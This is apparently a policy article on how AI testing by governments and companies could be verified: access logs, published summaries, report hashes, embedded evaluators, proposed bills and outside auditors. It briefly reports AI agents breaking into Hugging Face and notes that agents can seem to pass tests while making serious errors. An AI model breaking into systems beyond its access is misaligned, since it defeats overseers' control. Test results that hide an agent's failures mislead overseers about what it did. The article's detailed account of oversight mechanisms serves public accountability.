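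The public would learn from the assessors only if the assessors could publish some of their findings. Two private organisations, METR and Redwood Research, did this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and OpenAI invited them to investigate. According to Protect Democracy, they worked from about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Readers could compare the two accounts. However, OpenAI had chosen its investigators, and a government could also choose its own.

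Bucknall and colleagues proposed accreditation, which would check the testers rather than individual tests. An accrediting body could inspect their security and see whether their methods detected a known ability in a model. Outsiders could then verify that a team was competent and careful when the body examined it, but not that it had run a particular test properly or that its superiors had reported the result honestly. CAISI's staff, for example, would still answer to the same superiors after being accredited.

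### Access logs and published summaries

To check whether a test has turned into operational use, as companies fear, an inspector could instead examine a log of who used the model, when, and under which account. If the test was due to end on June 30 but the account was busy in July, or if people outside the testing team had logged in, the inspector would know to ask why. Axios reported that the August framework requires detailed access logs, but who may read them is not public.

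The NSA's inspector general could read classified logs, as could members of Congress's intelligence committees and their cleared staff, so the public could rely on someone other than the testers. An inspector general works inside the agency and knows its systems, while Congress is independent of the president but has few people who could interpret a long technical log. Some copies of the model might run on machines that kept no log, so whoever reviewed the logs would also need a list of every copy and a way to confirm that the list was complete.

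An inspector would need the record of the test itself to check the result as well as the use of the model. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent could appear to pass a test of booking the right flight even if it had made a serious mistake along the way. Likewise, the score on the cyber test might not show that the model got into the control system only because someone had left a password in the simulation.

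Published summaries would reach more people but prove less. A summary could give the model's version, the test dates, the broad subject, the number of attempts and the general finding without describing the secret flaw. Researchers could then use public flaws to test the released model for the same ability. If CAISI reported that a model was poor at attacking industrial equipment, but outside researchers easily got it to do so, those researchers would have reason to doubt the test.

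A summary could still leave out an embarrassing finding, or officials could change the summary before publication. Testers could make later changes to the full classified report detectable by publishing a hash of it on the day they finished. The hash would reveal nothing about the finding, but a cleared inspector could later use it to confirm that nobody had rewritten the report. The hash would not help if someone had pressured the testers before they finished writing.

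### Evaluators inside companies

A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is one of three major proposals, none of which is law, that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a civilian body, and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

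Evaluators inside a company could see models that it had not announced, which would answer the America First Policy Institute's complaint. They could also check that the version officials tested was the one that went on sale, and search the server logs for test questions instead of relying on the company's written promise not to keep them. But a classified test they ran on the company's machines would be as exposed as any other test there, so they would still need one of the technical or legal protections.

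The arrangement would also increase companies' fear of leaks, since the evaluators could learn far more than any tester with an API account. Outsiders could verify little unless the evaluators reported to Congress or published their findings. Even if the bill passed, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, so it can't settle the current disputes.

### Outside auditors

Outside auditors are due much sooner. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement. On December 3, the White House said six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

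The companies will choose the auditors, and the deadline for hiring them is a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The Associated Press had already pointed out that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role would be left for government testers if companies relied on their own evaluators and auditors.

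Auditors could still help government testers by checking the developer's promises about data. An auditor with access to the servers could look for stored test questions, confirm that the government's account bypassed ordinary abuse review, and find out who had opened its records. The auditor could look for the questions without learning them by searching for harmless marker phrases that the testers had put in them. A clean result would show only that the auditor found no copies in the places it searched. Nothing announced so far lets auditors examine what officials do with a company's model.
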